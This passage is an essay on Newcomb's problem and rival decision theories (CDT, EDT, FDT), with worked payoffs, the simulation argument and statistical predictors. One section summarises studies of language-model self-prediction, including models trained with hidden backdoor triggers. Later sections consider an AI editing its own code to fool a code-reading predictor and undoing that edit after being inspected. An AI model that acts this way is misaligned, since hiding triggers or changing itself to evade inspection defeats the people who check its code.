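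- Constrained maximiser: 100 + s × m × 100 − (1 − s) × e × 100
- Straightforward maximiser: 100 + s × e × 200

Relative to a baseline of $100, a constrained maximiser gains $100 whenever it cooperates with another of its kind and loses $100 whenever it is fooled. A straightforward maximiser gains $200 whenever it fools a constrained one. Let s be the share of constrained maximisers in the population, m the probability that two of them cooperate when they meet, and e the probability that a straightforward maximiser fools a constrained one when they meet. Constrained maximisers do better on average when m/e is greater than 1 + 1/s.

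If half the population are constrained maximisers, m has to be more than three times e for them to do better than straightforward maximisers. With m at 0.8 and e at 0.2, constrained maximisers average $130 and straightforward maximisers $120. If people are harder to read, with m at 0.6 and e at 0.3, constrained maximisers average $115 and straightforward maximisers $130. Constrained maximisers also have to be common enough. If they make up only a tenth of the population, m has to be more than 11 times e, and with m at 0.8 and e at 0.2 they average $90 while straightforward maximisers average $104.

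Franssen (1994), in *Constrained maximization reconsidered*, objects that the argument works only for a single newcomer to a population that follows fixed rules. If the others are rational too, they are also choosing their dispositions, so the newcomer can't take s as given. This is a serious problem for a theory of how a whole society comes to cooperate. It matters much less in Newcomb's problem, where the predictor follows a fixed rule and only the chooser has a decision to make.

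### Can an agent predict a choice it is still making?

Ben predicted his own choice and got it wrong. The philosophers Isaac Levi and Wolfgang Spohn argued that an agent can't even assign probabilities to its options while it is still deciding between them, a view Levi summarized as "deliberation crowds out prediction."

One of their arguments starts from a standard way to measure how strongly someone believes something, which is to find the odds at which they would bet on it. Suppose you are unsure whether to take one box or two, and a friend offers a bet that pays you $5,000,000 if you take both. You would accept at almost any odds and then take both boxes to win. Your willingness to bet shows what you would do for $5,000,000, but it is very little evidence of what you expected to do before the offer. So if probabilities are simply betting odds, you seem to have none for your own options.

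Another argument is that probabilities about your own choice would have no use. EDT evaluates each option by supposing that you take it, so it doesn't use the probability that you will take one box.

Wlodek Rabinowicz examined these arguments in 2002 and concluded that people can predict their own choices while deliberating. James Joyce replied to Levi in the same year that the betting argument relies on a flawed model of how to measure belief. The reply is convincing, because offering a bet could change a belief that already existed, just as a hot thermometer warms the water it is meant to measure. Joyce also argued that people's beliefs about their own decisions are self-fulfilling, and that they need such beliefs to reach a decision. *Deliberation Welcomes Prediction* (Alan Hájek, 2016) rebuts several more arguments for the thesis that deliberation rules out self-prediction. Everyday experience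 seems to support the critics, since a diner can read the whole menu with an open mind and still think they will probably order the usual.

The objection that a probability is useless if it plays no part in choosing is weaker than it looks. The probability can still be accurate or inaccurate, and other people may want to know it, as the driver in the desert certainly does.

Even if the critics are right, an agent that tries to report its policy has a difficulty that an outside predictor doesn't. It can forecast its choice as an observer would, from its record and general character, but it may miss a consideration that will occur to it only when it faces the boxes. Or it can decide now and report the decision, as Cara did, but the report will be wrong if the agent changes its mind before Saturday. Reporting may also affect the choice, since someone who has announced "one box" in front of friends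 may stick to it out of embarrassment.

### Language models that forecast themselves

Researchers can test self-prediction in language models by asking a model what it would do and then running it. In *Looking Inward*, Binder and colleagues (2024) trained models to predict features of their own answers to hypothetical prompts, such as the second character of the answer. They then trained a second model on records of the first model's behaviour to make the same predictions. The first model predicted its own behaviour better than the second model did, which suggests that it was using something beyond those records. The advantage didn't extend to more complex tasks.

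Later results are mixed. *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (Song, Hu and Mahowald, 2025) tested 21 open models on grammar and word prediction. It compared each model's answers to questions about a piece of language with the probabilities the model gave to the words. If a model had special access to itself, its answers should have matched its own probabilities better than they matched a very similar model's. The paper found no evidence of this.

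Betley and colleagues (2025), in *Tell Me About Yourself*, came closer to the case of a hidden branch. They trained models on examples of a behaviour, such as choosing risky gambles, without ever describing it. When asked about themselves, the models described themselves as risk-seeking. The team also gave some models a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. These models could sometimes report that they had a backdoor even when the trigger was absent, but by default they could not output the trigger. A predictor with only such a report would know that the program contained a hidden branch, but would still have to run the program on the right input to find out whether seeing two boxes triggers it.

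## Two cases for one box: the same procedure runs twice, or the chooser may be the simulation

The earnings of different programs don't settle what a chooser should do at the boxes. Two arguments for taking only one box are meant to persuade even a committed two-boxer. The first is that the same decision procedure produces both the prediction and the choice, so the chooser should pick the output that is best when it occurs in both. The second is that the chooser might be the predictor's simulation, in which case the predictor hasn't filled the opaque box yet.

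### Choosing what the procedure outputs

*Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) proposes functional decision theory (FDT) as a rival to CDT and EDT. An FDT agent treats its decision as the output of a fixed mathematical function and picks the output that would have the best results. It counts the effects of each possible output wherever the function is computed, whereas a CDT agent compares physical acts.

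The opening example in "Functional Decision Theory" is a pair of twins who reason identically and sit in separate rooms. Each can cooperate or defect. If both cooperate, they get $1,000,000 each, and if both defect, they get $1,000 each. If only one defects, she gets $1,001,000 and her sister gets nothing. A twin who follows causal decision theory (CDT) defects, because her choice can't affect her sister's and defecting always adds $1,000. Her sister reasons the same way, so both leave with $1,000. A twin who follows functional decision theory (FDT) cooperates, because she recognizes that her sister will reach the same conclusion she does. In Newcomb's problem, the predictor's model of the chooser takes the place of the sister.

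FDT has two close forerunners. Wei Dai's updateless decision theory (2009) recommends the policy that looked best before the agent observed anything. Yudkowsky's timeless decision theory (2010) recommends that agents choose as if they were determining the output of the computation they run. *Cheating Death in Damascus* (Levinstein and Soares, 2020) defended FDT in the *Journal of Philosophy*.

Yudkowsky and Soares illustrate the link between choice and prediction with two calculators on opposite sides of the globe. If someone enters 6288 + 1048 on each, both show 7336. Neither display causes the other, but both depend on the same sum. They call this subjunctive dependence. A coincidental match doesn't count, so if a calculator in Paris and one in Tokyo both happen to be pink, buying a green one in Paris instead wouldn't have changed the color of the one in Tokyo.

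This lets FDT separate Newcomb's problem from cases like Nozick's story of the son and the inherited disease, because a predictor works out what the agent will decide and a gene does not. Yudkowsky and Soares use a similar story in which a lesion causes both a love of smoking and lung cancer, while smoking itself is harmless. Suppose that, before the prediction is made, a follower of CDT could sign a binding commitment to take one box. She would sign it, because it makes the million more likely. If, before the cancer spreads, she could sign a similar commitment to give up smoking, she would refuse, because it does nothing for her health. A two-boxer can correctly answer that the first commitment helps only because it comes before the prediction, but the example still shows that the two problems differ in a way that matters to CDT.

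### The formula, and Newcomb's problem worked through it

In symbols, the rule is:

FDT(P, G, x) = the act a with the highest value of E[ V | do( FDT(P, G, x) = a ) ]

As before, x is the input. P stands for the agent's probabilities, G for a graph of what depends on what, V for the value of the outcome, and E for the expected value. In the "do" operation, which comes from Judea Pearl's work on causation, the agent sets one variable in its model of the world, recalculates everything that depends on it, and leaves the rest unchanged.

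CDT uses the same operation on a different variable:

CDT(P, G, x) = the act a with the highest value of E[ V | do( act = a ), given x ]

A follower of CDT intervenes on the physical act, while a follower of FDT intervenes on the output that the decision procedure returns for x. The intervention on the output happens only in the agent's model and doesn't change the actual agent or predictor. FDT appears on both sides of its own formula, but this isn't a vicious circle, because the agent needs only a variable that stands for its output and doesn't need to know its value in advance.

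Suppose the predictor is right 99% of the time. The calculation goes as follows:

1. In the chooser's graph, one arrow runs from the procedure's output to the act and another runs from the output to the prediction. The prediction determines what is in the opaque box.
2. Set the output to "one box". The opaque box is now full with probability 0.99, so this output is worth 0.99 × 1,000,000 = $990,000.
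3. Set the output to "both boxes". The opaque box is now full with probability 0.01, so this output is worth 0.01 × 1,001,000 + 0.99 × 1,000 = $11,000.
4. The procedure therefore outputs "one box".

Under CDT, the chooser sets only the act, which has no causal effect on the prediction, so taking both boxes comes out $1,000 ahead as usual. If the predictor reads code and meets the four conditions, then under FDT taking one box yields $1,000,000 and taking both yields $1,000.

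EDT gives the same figures as FDT in this problem, because the act is good evidence about the prediction. The two theories differ when the chooser already knows the outcome. FDT recommends paying the driver after reaching town in Parfit's hitchhiker, and taking one box when both boxes are transparent and the chooser can see the million.

A hidden branch doesn't help an agent that follows FDT, because whatever the branch makes the program do at the boxes is part of the procedure's output for x. If the branch makes the program take both boxes, that output's value is the $11,000 in step 3. Looking like a one-boxer and then taking both boxes would work only if the act could change without changing the prediction, but in FDT's graph both depend on the same output.

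The same goes for a last-minute change of mind. Suppose a follower of FDT is almost certain that she will take one box, and therefore 99% sure that the box is full. If she considers taking the extra $1,000 as well, she evaluates that option by setting her output to "both boxes", and under that supposition the box is probably empty. She can't keep her confidence that it is full, because that confidence depended on her output being "one box".

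FDT doesn't recommend honesty for its own sake. If Omega's scanner is broken and Omega instead asks the agent what it will choose, FDT recommends saying "one box" and then taking both, just as CDT and EDT do. The forecast then depends on the procedure's output when asked, so its output when choosing boxes has no effect on the forecast.

Step 3 is a weak point in the calculation. If the procedure in fact returns "one box" for x, it does so as a matter of mathematics, so reasoning from any other output means supposing something as impossible as 6288 + 1048 equalling 7337. Yudkowsky and Soares have no general method for reasoning from such suppositions. They also can't yet say how an agent would discover which things depend on its procedure's output. They call this perhaps the largest open problem for FDT and take the graph as given.

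### Does a good disposition make the act rational?

In *On Functional Decision Theory*, Schwarz sets out the objections of a philosopher who refereed Yudkowsky and Soares's paper for a journal. In one example, you have done something that would ruin you if it became public, and a blackmailer will keep quiet for a single payment of $1. The blackmailer is extremely good at predicting who will pay, though not infallible, and you will never be in a similar situation again.

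Functional decision theory (FDT) recommends refusing to pay blackmailers, because they rarely approach people who would refuse. Schwarz thinks you should obviously pay, because the blackmailer has already approached you and you can't change that now. As in the toxin puzzle, a disposition can be profitable even if acting on it isn't rational. Likewise, someone who can see a million in the box does better by taking both boxes.

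Schwarz also questions whether followers of FDT do better. Among people who already face a blackmailer, followers of CDT do better. Over whole lives, the result depends on the world they live in, since somebody might set out to punish followers of FDT. He also thinks there are other ways to design an agent that resists blackmail, such as giving a follower of CDT enough pride that it would rather be ruined than pay.

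In a stranger example, a man is deciding whether to have children. He knows they would make him miserable, but he values existing, even miserably. He has reason to think his father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT recommended against having children, he would probably never have been born, so FDT recommends that he have them. Followers of CDT would be happier in this situation. The example is a problem for FDT in general, because the man's choice depends on another person's use of the same theory. It is a weaker objection to FDT's argument for one-boxing, where the other run of the procedure is a predictor's model of this particular chooser.

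Yudkowsky and Soares's best reply is that Newcomb's predictor rewards agents for the decision it predicts, regardless of how they reach it. They contrast it with a predictor that rewards agents for following the rule "pick whichever option comes first in the alphabet", which would be unfair to everyone who reasons in another way. In Newcomb's problem, any program can get the million if it takes one box.

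This reply is strongest when the predictor can't be wrong. A commenter on Schwarz's post pointed out that the situations in which CDT does better are impossible with an infallible predictor. Schwarz answered that he had meant predictors that sometimes make mistakes. A code-reading predictor that meets the four conditions makes no mistakes, so he can't appeal to a lucky two-boxer with $1,001,000. He can still say that if the box is empty, taking only that box would be worth nothing and taking both is worth $1,000. FDT's supporters reject that comparison because it holds the prediction fixed while changing the output it depends on, and neither side has an argument that the other must accept.

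Schwarz's more technical objection is harder to answer. When mathematicians suppose something false in order to refute it, they accept whatever follows, including contradictions. If FDT uses suppositions of that kind, it's true that the opaque box would be empty if FDT recommended two-boxing, but equally true that the box would contain a million, or anything else.

He asks why the chooser shouldn't suppose something possible instead, such as "I am the kind of agent who takes one box here". This would be easy to evaluate with a code-reading predictor, because different code would have led to a different reading. But FDT would then lose most of its force against a two-boxer, because the chooser would be considering which code was better to have before the reading, and the two-boxer already agrees that it was one-boxing code.

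### Which processes run the same algorithm?

FDT also needs the chooser and the predictor to compute the same thing, or at least things that depend on each other. MacAskill (2019), in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, argues that there is often no fact about whether they do. He imagines a foreign calculator that shows a minus sign exactly when ours doesn't, so for 6288 + 1048 it shows −7336. It may add the numbers and then reverse the sign. Or people in that country may use the minus sign for positive numbers, in which case the calculator is doing exactly what ours does.

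MacAskill thinks nothing in the calculator itself determines which of these descriptions is correct. If so, whether the predictor runs the chooser's algorithm depends on how we interpret its symbols, and so does whether FDT recommends one box or two.

One good reply, from a commenter, is to suppose that the simulation answers in French. The chooser can compare a world where the outputs are "one box" and "une boîte" with one where they are "two boxes" and "deux boîtes", without deciding whether the two runs count as the same algorithm. The chooser only needs to know how the outputs correspond, which is clear from the rules of the game. For example, if the predictor puts in the million whenever its simulation prints −1, then −1 means one box.

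The reply doesn't solve a broader problem that MacAskill raises. On most accounts of computation, a physical process can run many algorithms at once. Part of the US economy might happen to match the steps of the chooser's procedure, and FDT would then have to suppose that a different choice would have changed the economy too. Abram Demski, who defends FDT in a reply to MacAskill's post, agrees that a successful theory must avoid this result. He thinks we already need a fact about which computations are running, for example to say which physical systems can suffer, but that need doesn't supply the missing account. The gap matters less for a code-reading predictor, because it got its copy of the program from the chooser and uses the program's output to decide what to put in the box.

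MacAskill also objects that many predictors never model the chooser's procedure. A predictor might know only that Scots tend to take one box and the English tend to take both. FDT would most naturally treat that forecast as only a correlation and recommend taking both boxes, which seems to defeat the purpose of a theory meant to justify one-boxing. Several commenters are happy with that result, because giving up the $1,000 wouldn't change an English chooser's nationality. If they are right, FDT supports one-boxing only when the prediction depends on what the chooser's own procedure outputs.

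One of MacAskill's examples has two open boxes, Left and Right. Taking Right costs $100. Taking Left is free, but Left may contain a bomb that would burn you to death. A predictor simulated you long ago and put a bomb in Left only if it predicted that you would take Right. It makes one mistake in a trillion trillion predictions. FDT recommends taking Left even though you can see a bomb in it, along with a note saying that the predictor expected you to take Right.

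MacAskill considers this absurd, because you know you will die. Demski replies that the policy of taking Left saves $100 in all but one case in a trillion trillion. On his view, someone who sees the bomb is like a gambler who made an excellent bet and lost. This argument supports the policy much better than it supports taking Left after you have seen the bomb.

Another commenter asks what the simulation saw. If the predictor showed it the same bomb and note, then someone who would take Left and sees a bomb is almost certainly the simulation. Taking Left would then hurt nobody and save the real person $100.

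### The chooser who may be inside the predictor

Aaronson had already used this kind of doubt to argue for one-boxing in 2005. He claims that predicting a choice requires a copy of the chooser, which follows from his definition of "you" as anything that suffices to predict your future behaviour. Since the chooser can't tell whether they are the original or the copy, they have to consider what their choice would do in either case. If they are the copy, taking one box causes the predictor to put in the million. He likes the argument because it lets him take one box without believing that the future affects the past. The simulated choice comes first, then the predictor decides whether to fill the box, and then the real person chooses. He assumes that the simulated chooser also tries to maximise the real person's earnings.

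Neal analyses the idea in more detail and limits his claim to highly accurate prediction. He thinks CDT rightly recommends taking both boxes against a statistical predictor. But he argues that predicting with, say, 99.99% accuracy would require simulating each person's thoughts and surroundings in detail, since a choice might depend on whether someone's pencil breaks during a calculation.

Neal also assumes functionalism, the view that consciousness depends on how a system works, not on what it is made of. Under that assumption, a sufficiently detailed simulation of the chooser would be conscious, and its experience would be just like the real chooser's. He finds it strange that earlier writers didn't notice that the chooser might therefore be the simulation. In 1979, David Lewis described predicting a person's choice by putting a replica of them in a replica of their situation, but he didn't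 mention that the person might wonder whether they were the replica.

The choice has different effects depending on who is making it:

| | You are the real chooser | You are the simulation |
|---|---|---|
| What your choice determines | Which boxes the real person takes | Whether the opaque box gets the million |
| Effect of taking one box instead of both | The real person loses $1,000 | The real person gains $1,000,000 |

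Two-boxing no longer dominates, so a follower of CDT who can't tell which column applies has to weigh the two columns by probability. Neal assumes the two possibilities are equally likely, which gives one-boxing an advantage of 0.5 × 1,000,000 − 0.5 × 1,000 = $499,500. The predictor's accuracy doesn't affect this figure, because CDT counts only what this one choice causes. EDT also recommends one box, by a margin of $999,000 times the accuracy, because it also counts the likelihood that the other chooser will do the same.

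The probability of being the simulation can be far below one half. Let c be that probability. If the chooser cares about the real person's money, one-boxing is better when:

c × 1,000,000 > (1 − c) × 1,000

This simplifies to c > 1,000/1,001,000, or about 0.001. A chooser who thinks there is even a 1% chance of being the simulation should take one box, which is worth 0.01 × 1,000,000 − 0.99 × 1,000 = $9,010 more on average than taking both.

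The calculation depends on what the simulated chooser wants. The simulation probably ends soon after the choice, so the simulated chooser won't get to spend any money. If a chooser would care only about themselves when simulated, they should ignore the possibility of being the simulation, and CDT again recommends taking both boxes.

Neal thinks it would be bizarre to be so indifferent to someone with nearly identical thoughts, especially since the chooser might be that person. He adds that people change from minute to minute, so this kind of selfishness would also mean not caring about one's own future. That comparison goes too far, because people usually expect to become their future selves, whereas a simulated chooser about to end does not expect to become the real one. One commenter on MacAskill's post thinks humans plausibly do have some such selfish values. Still, a little concern for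 the real person is enough to favor one-boxing. If the chooser is equally likely to be real or simulated, one-boxing is better as long as the simulated chooser values a dollar for the real person at more than a tenth of a cent.

The argument also works only if the chooser can't rule out being the simulation. If simulated people had no experiences, any conscious chooser would know they were real. Neal says in that case he would treat the simulation like a statistical predictor and take both boxes.

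A predictor could easily copy a computer program and its artificial surroundings and predict its choice perfectly. But Neal isn't sure whether two identical runs would amount to two conscious beings or one, and he doubts that the right answer for a program must be the right answer for a human. One could avoid the question by giving the program an explicit probability that its current run is the predictor's. CDT's calculation would then work whether or not the program was conscious.

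### Several unreliable simulations

If a predictor can't simulate someone perfectly, it might run several simulations with some randomness in each and go by the majority. Neal works through the case of three simulations. He considers only choosers who randomise on purpose, and assumes that the real chooser and all three simulations take one box with the same probability, t. The probability that at least two simulations take one box is t³ + 3t²(1 − t). The real person's average payoff is therefore:

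1,000,000 × [t³ + 3t²(1 − t)] + 1,000 × (1 − t)

The average payoff is highest when t is about 0.99983, which means taking both boxes about once in 6,000 times. If only one simulation takes both, the other two outvote it and the box still contains the million. The real chooser occasionally gets an extra $1,000 by taking both. The average payoff is $1,000,000.08, eight cents more than from always taking one box.

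Neal thinks the result matters despite the eight cents, because it refutes the idea that the real and simulated choosers are one person who must always choose the same way. It does refute that idea for choosers who toss separate coins, but it doesn't apply to a deterministic program that gets exactly the same input in both runs.

The three simulations also show a difference between FDT and CDT. A chooser who could be any of the four has a 3/4 chance of being a simulation, but a simulated vote matters only if the other two disagree. One-boxing is therefore better under CDT when:

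3/4 × 2t(1 − t) × 1,000,000 > 1/4 × 1,000

At t = 0.99983 the two sides are almost exactly equal, and Neal shows that a chooser who moved slightly away from the optimum would want to move back. But if the chooser is certain that all the others will take both boxes (t = 0), one vote can't change the majority, so CDT recommends taking both. If all four reason this way, the real person leaves with $1,000. FDT avoids this because it selects one value of t for every run of the procedure.

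### A predictor that never runs the program

A predictor that reads the agent's code could prove what the program will output without simulating anyone. For the three-line program, the proof would take only a moment.

A chooser who knows that the predictor works this way has no reason to think they are a simulation. The probability c is therefore 0, below the threshold of about 0.001, and CDT recommends taking both boxes. The predictor can prove that a follower of CDT will take both, so it leaves the opaque box empty.

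A defender of the simulation argument could say that any sufficiently accurate model of a conscious person is itself conscious, even if the model is a proof. This is plausible for a proof that works through someone's thoughts one at a time, but much less so for one that can skip most of them. For example, a commenter on Aaronson's post noted that if Aaronson's solution became famous, a predictor could just check whether the chooser knew and accepted it. The predictor wouldn't need a copy of the chooser, so the argument for one-boxing would no longer apply to the people who believed it.

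A chooser who is unsure of the predictor's method may still have reason to take one box. Suppose they think there is a 1% chance that the predictor uses a conscious simulation, and that if it does, they are equally likely to be real or simulated. Their probability of being the simulation is then 0.5%, about five times the threshold. This reason disappears if they learn that the predictor only writes proofs.

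FDT still recommends taking one box. Yudkowsky and Soares allow the predictor to use a simulation, a mental model or notes on scratch paper, as long as its forecast depends on what the chooser's procedure outputs. A forecast based on a correct proof meets this condition, because a correct proof can't show that a program returns "one box" when it returns "both boxes". Setting the output to "both boxes" therefore changes the prediction and leaves the opaque box empty, so FDT still compares $1,000,000 for one-boxing with $1,000 for two-boxing.

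However, Schwarz's technical objection is more pressing when the predictor writes a proof instead of running a simulation. The chooser then has to imagine that a theorem is false while still trusting the rest of mathematics, which is harder than picturing a second machine printing something else.

Demski accepts that this is a serious problem. He points to simplified models in which the acts that count as possible for an agent depend on what it can prove about itself, so even a deterministic agent has real alternatives to compare. He also says some simplified versions of FDT fail when the agent can work out the predictor's reasoning.

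Of the two arguments, only FDT's still works if the predictor proves what the agent will do instead of simulating it. But FDT lacks a full account of how to suppose that a program outputs something it doesn't. Aaronson and Neal's argument doesn't need one because it uses ordinary causes and probabilities, but it gives people a reason to take one box only if they might be the simulation.

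## The case for two boxes after the reading, and for one-boxing code before it

A follower of CDT who is sure of not being a simulation takes both boxes, even if the predictor knows every line of their code. They can accept that the reading was accurate and still argue that their choice can't affect it, because it is already over.

In 1978, the philosophers Allan Gibbard and William Harper framed the dominance argument as a comparison between what would happen if the chooser took both boxes and what would happen if they took one. David Lewis made the same comparison in "Why Ain'cha Rich?" (1981). *The philosopher's paradox* (Viger, Hoefer and Viger, 2019) treats Gibbard and Harper's analysis as the standard one.

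Neither comparison depends on how the predictor works. If the predictor takes its reading on Friday and the chooser picks on Saturday, nothing the chooser does on Saturday can change the record, whether it contains the answer to one question or every connection in the chooser's brain. A more complete reading only makes a two-boxer more certain that the opaque box is empty, and taking both boxes then still yields $1,000 instead of nothing.

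Joyce thinks CDT is right about Newcomb's problem, even though he defines the problem to include the brain examination. According to Neal, Joyce also requires that the chooser be free to reconsider, and he argues that this freedom is compatible with his other conditions.

In a vivid version of the argument from Nozick's 1969 essay, a friend of yours sits behind the boxes and can see into the opaque one. The friend isn't allowed to speak, but you know that, whatever they saw, they would tell you to take both. This advice is odd when the predictor has read you completely, because a friend who sees the million is watching you prepare to take one box, and so is hoping for something that won't happen. Still, advice can be good even if the person giving it knows that nobody will follow it.

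### Why aren't you rich?

One-boxers famously taunt two-boxers with the question "If you're so smart, why ain'cha rich?" One-boxers usually do leave richer, which is a problem for a theory that recommends two-boxing and is supposed to help people get what they want.

Joyce answered the taunt in a 1999 book, which *Newcomb's Problem and Regret of Rationality* quotes. In his version, a psychologist makes the forecast, Rachel takes the $1,000 and Irene refuses it. Rachel says she isn't rich because the psychologist knew she was the type who takes the money, so $1,000 was the most she could have got. Irene asks whether Rachel wishes she were the refusing type. Rachel admits she does, but she is wishing for the options Irene had, and she still thinks both of them should have taken the $1,000.

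Yudkowsky replies that a rational agent should never envy someone merely for their choice. Rachel could reasonably envy Irene's genes if the psychologist rewarded genes. But if she envies only Irene's decision to refuse the $1,000, she should refuse it too.

This reply is stronger when the predictor reads code than when the predictor is a psychologist. A psychologist might wrongly judge Rachel to be the refusing type, so her type and her choice can differ. If the predictor has read her completely, being Irene's type just means being a program that takes one box on this input, so Rachel has nothing else to envy. She can still answer that refusing the money on Saturday wouldn't have caused her to be a different program on Friday. She and Yudkowsky disagree about what the box would have held if she had refused.

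They also measure success differently. In *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory*, Sjölander (2026) complains that decision theorists often say one theory outperforms another without defining good performance. He proposes asking how a whole population would do if something such as education made everyone follow a given theory. In Newcomb's problem, the result would depend on when people were taught. If they were taught before the readings, those who learned to take one box would each leave with $999,000 more than those who learned to take both. If they were taught after the readings, and the predictor hadn't foreseen it, learning to take both would earn each person an extra $1,000.

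### A predictor with nothing but statistics

Neal thinks people would accept the causal argument more readily if they could picture how the predictor works, so he describes how somebody with enough money and few scruples could run the game today with a statistical predictor. The predictor sorts people into categories. One category might be people born in North America who have never taken a philosophy course, are under 180 cm tall and have a brain volume above 1,300 cubic centimetres. The predictor needs to know the size of each category and the share of its members who take one box.

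In one of his examples, category A contains 80% of the population, and 5% of its members take one box. Category B contains the other 20%, and 55% of its members take one box. If the predictor goes by the majority in each category, it will be right about 73% of one-boxers and 89% of two-boxers. Neal wants the two rates to be equal, so the predictor has to randomise:

1. It predicts one-boxing for everyone in category B.
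2. For each person in category A, it predicts one-boxing with probability 0.139 and two-boxing otherwise.

Out of every 100 people, 15 are one-boxers, 4 in A and 11 in B. The predictor is right about all 11 in B and, on average, 13.9% of the 4 in A, so its accuracy for one-boxers is (11 + 0.139 × 4)/15, or 0.770. The other 85 are two-boxers, 76 in A and 9 in B. The predictor is right, on average, about 86.1% of the 76 in A and none of the 9 in B, so its accuracy for two-boxers is also 0.770.

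In a second example, with three categories, the predictor's accuracy reaches 0.707. Neal made up the shares in both examples, so neither figure estimates how predictable real people are. He claims only that such a predictor could do substantially better in the real world than EDT's threshold of 0.5005.

The predictor would need some deceit to find out the true shares. People may not do with real money what they say they would do in a hypothetical case, so the predictor has to watch them play. It hasn't earned a reputation yet, so it bribes people to say that it predicted them correctly. If the data don't allow the accuracy it advertised, it tries other figures until one fits. After that it can run honest games.

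There is a little evidence that this could work. In 1992 the psychologists Eldar Shafir and Amos Tversky told 40 people that a computer program had predicted their next choice from their earlier ones in the session. No such program existed. With about a dollar at stake, 65% took one box. The researchers then found a simple rule, based on the earlier choices, that would have correctly predicted 70% of the one-boxers and 71% of the two-boxers. Neal notes that these rates are probably too high, because the researchers picked the rule using the same 40 people.

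To show why he would take both boxes, Neal first describes a game in which the predictor doesn't forecast individual choices. Suppose every adult in Toronto learns that either 80% of them take one box or only 20% do. The predictor knows which, and fills everyone's opaque box in the first case and no one's in the second. A Torontonian who considers both cases equally likely, sees themselves as typical, and decides to take one box should then be 80% confident that it is full. Under EDT, taking one box is worth $800,000 and taking both is worth $201,000. But the opaque boxes are either all full or all empty, so two-boxers always get $1,000 more than one-boxers, and the objection that two-boxers end up poorer doesn't apply.

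Neal then restores the individual forecasts. In his example, a predictor is right 80% of the time about the people of a town settled by Norwegians and Italians. It might be using church membership lists, library records or bowling scores, and the chooser doesn't know which. Neal argues that if you knew what connected your choice to the forecast, you would take both boxes whatever the connection was, so you should also take both without knowing it.

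The philosopher Arif Ahmed, who defends EDT, rejects this step. He was answering John Pollock, who imagined that a gene explained the forecasts and that a chooser could take a test to learn which variant they had. Ahmed says the chooser faces different problems before and after the test, because once they know the result, their choice is no longer evidence about what is in the box. The rational choice may therefore differ too.

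Ahmed's reply is consistent, but it has the strange consequence that a follower of EDT should refuse the test even if it is free. If each variant is equally common, people who take the test and then take both boxes get $501,000 on average. Under EDT, one-boxing without the test has an expected value of $800,000 when the predictor is right 80% of the time.

Neal's argument is convincing for bowling scores, but much less so for a predictor that has read the chooser's reasoning. In Toronto, taking one box never makes anyone richer than their neighbours. But a code-reading predictor fills each chooser's boxes according to what that chooser will do, so one-boxers end up richer. Neal would take one box if the predictor simulated his thoughts, but only because he might be the simulation.

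### Which code to hand in

The two camps agree if the choice comes before the reading. Suppose you write a program to play for you, and a competent human programmer reads it, fills the boxes accordingly and then runs it. Someone who follows CDT will also hand in a one-boxing program, because doing so causes the programmer to put in the million.

The causal value of the code depends on whether the predictor has already read it. Before the reading, a follower of CDT would pay up to $999,000 to replace a two-boxing program with a one-boxing one. After the reading, they would pay nothing for that replacement and up to $1,000 to reverse it.

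People with enough self-control can do something similar by committing to one box before the prediction. In *Binding and pre-emptive binding in Newcomb's Problem*, Schwarz describes this as turning your future self into an automaton that carries out the plan. The automaton takes one box, but Schwarz doesn't count this as deciding to take one. He thinks a rational agent can end up one-boxing but can't rationally decide to do so when facing the boxes.

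An AI that can edit its own source code can easily make itself a one-boxer before the reading. Yudkowsky pointed out in 2008 that a two-boxing AI will rewrite itself to take one box if it considers in advance that it might face Newcomb's problem. But if the AI still reasons as CDT recommends and can still change its code, it will expect to gain $1,000 by undoing the edit as soon as the reading is over. A complete reading would reveal this, and the predictor would leave the opaque box empty. The AI therefore has to give up either its ability to edit its code or the reasoning that would lead it to undo the edit.

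An AI may also want to prepare for predictors whose rules it doesn't know yet. Yudkowsky says it should become the sort of agent that generally does well in problems like Newcomb's. Schwarz doubts that one-boxers do generally do well. In a case he calls Newcomb's Revenge, the two boxes are the same, but a demon has put in the million only if you would take *both* boxes in the original problem. Everyone takes both boxes here. Those who would one-box in the original get $1,000, and those who would two-box get $1,001,000.

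Being a one-boxer is worth $999,000 in the original game and costs $1,000,000 in the Revenge game. If these were the only two games, becoming a one-boxer would pay only if the original was at least slightly more likely. Schwarz sees no reason to think it is. One of his readers does, because people often reward others for being trustworthy, whereas hardly anyone behaves like the demon. Schwarz replies that real people also care about one another and about their own integrity and reputation, so everyday cooperation may not be much like Newcomb's problem. Schwarz's objection is a good one against editing yourself without knowing which game is coming, but it doesn't apply to an AI that has been told the rules before the predictor arrives.

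### A reading on each side of the edit

Suppose an AI that follows CDT first considers these problems on a Wednesday, the only day it can edit itself. It will play one game on Saturday and another on Sunday. One predictor copied the AI's complete code on Monday and will use that copy to decide whether to fill the box for Saturday's game. A different predictor will copy the code on Friday for Sunday's game. The AI knows which predictor runs which game.

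Let q be the AI's probability that Saturday's opaque box will be full. The edit can't change what the first predictor copied on Monday, so CDT uses the same q for every option. Here are three of them:

| What the AI does on Wednesday | Value according to CDT | What an AI that does this collects |
|---|---|---|
| Leaves its code alone and takes both boxes each day | q × 1,000,000 + 2,000 | $2,000 |
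| Edits itself to take one box on Sunday only | q × 1,000,000 + 1,001,000 | $1,001,000 |
| Edits itself to take one box on both days | q × 1,000,000 + 1,000,000 | $2,000,000 |

CDT recommends the middle row. One-boxing on Sunday is worth $999,000 more than two-boxing, because the edit will change the result of Friday's reading. One-boxing on Saturday would lose $1,000 and gain nothing. The AI therefore changes how it responds to Friday's reading but not how it responds to Monday's.

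The last column assumes that both readings are complete. Monday's code already contained whatever would lead the AI to make its edit on Wednesday, so the first predictor could work out the edit and its effect on Saturday's choice. That predictor leaves Saturday's box empty for an AI that makes the middle edit and fills it for one that makes the bottom edit, so FDT recommends the bottom row. A follower of CDT will say that the last column compares AIs whose code already differed on Monday, and that by Wednesday it is too late for an AI to become one of the others.

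CDT's recommendation depends on when the predictor copies the code. The first predictor might still be calculating on Thursday, but the edit can't affect its calculations if they use Monday's code. If the predictor came back on Thursday for a new copy, CDT would recommend one-boxing on Saturday as well.

If the AI had thought about the games on the Sunday before, both readings would still have been in the future. CDT would have recommended taking one box in both games, and the AI would have collected $2,000,000. Thinking of it three days late costs the AI $999,000. A defender of CDT can compare this with insurance, which is worth buying only before a fire. The comparison is only partly fair, because the predictor rewards agents for being disposed to take one box after the reading, whereas insurers don't pay people for being disposed to buy a policy after a fire.

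### Was the choice over before the reading?

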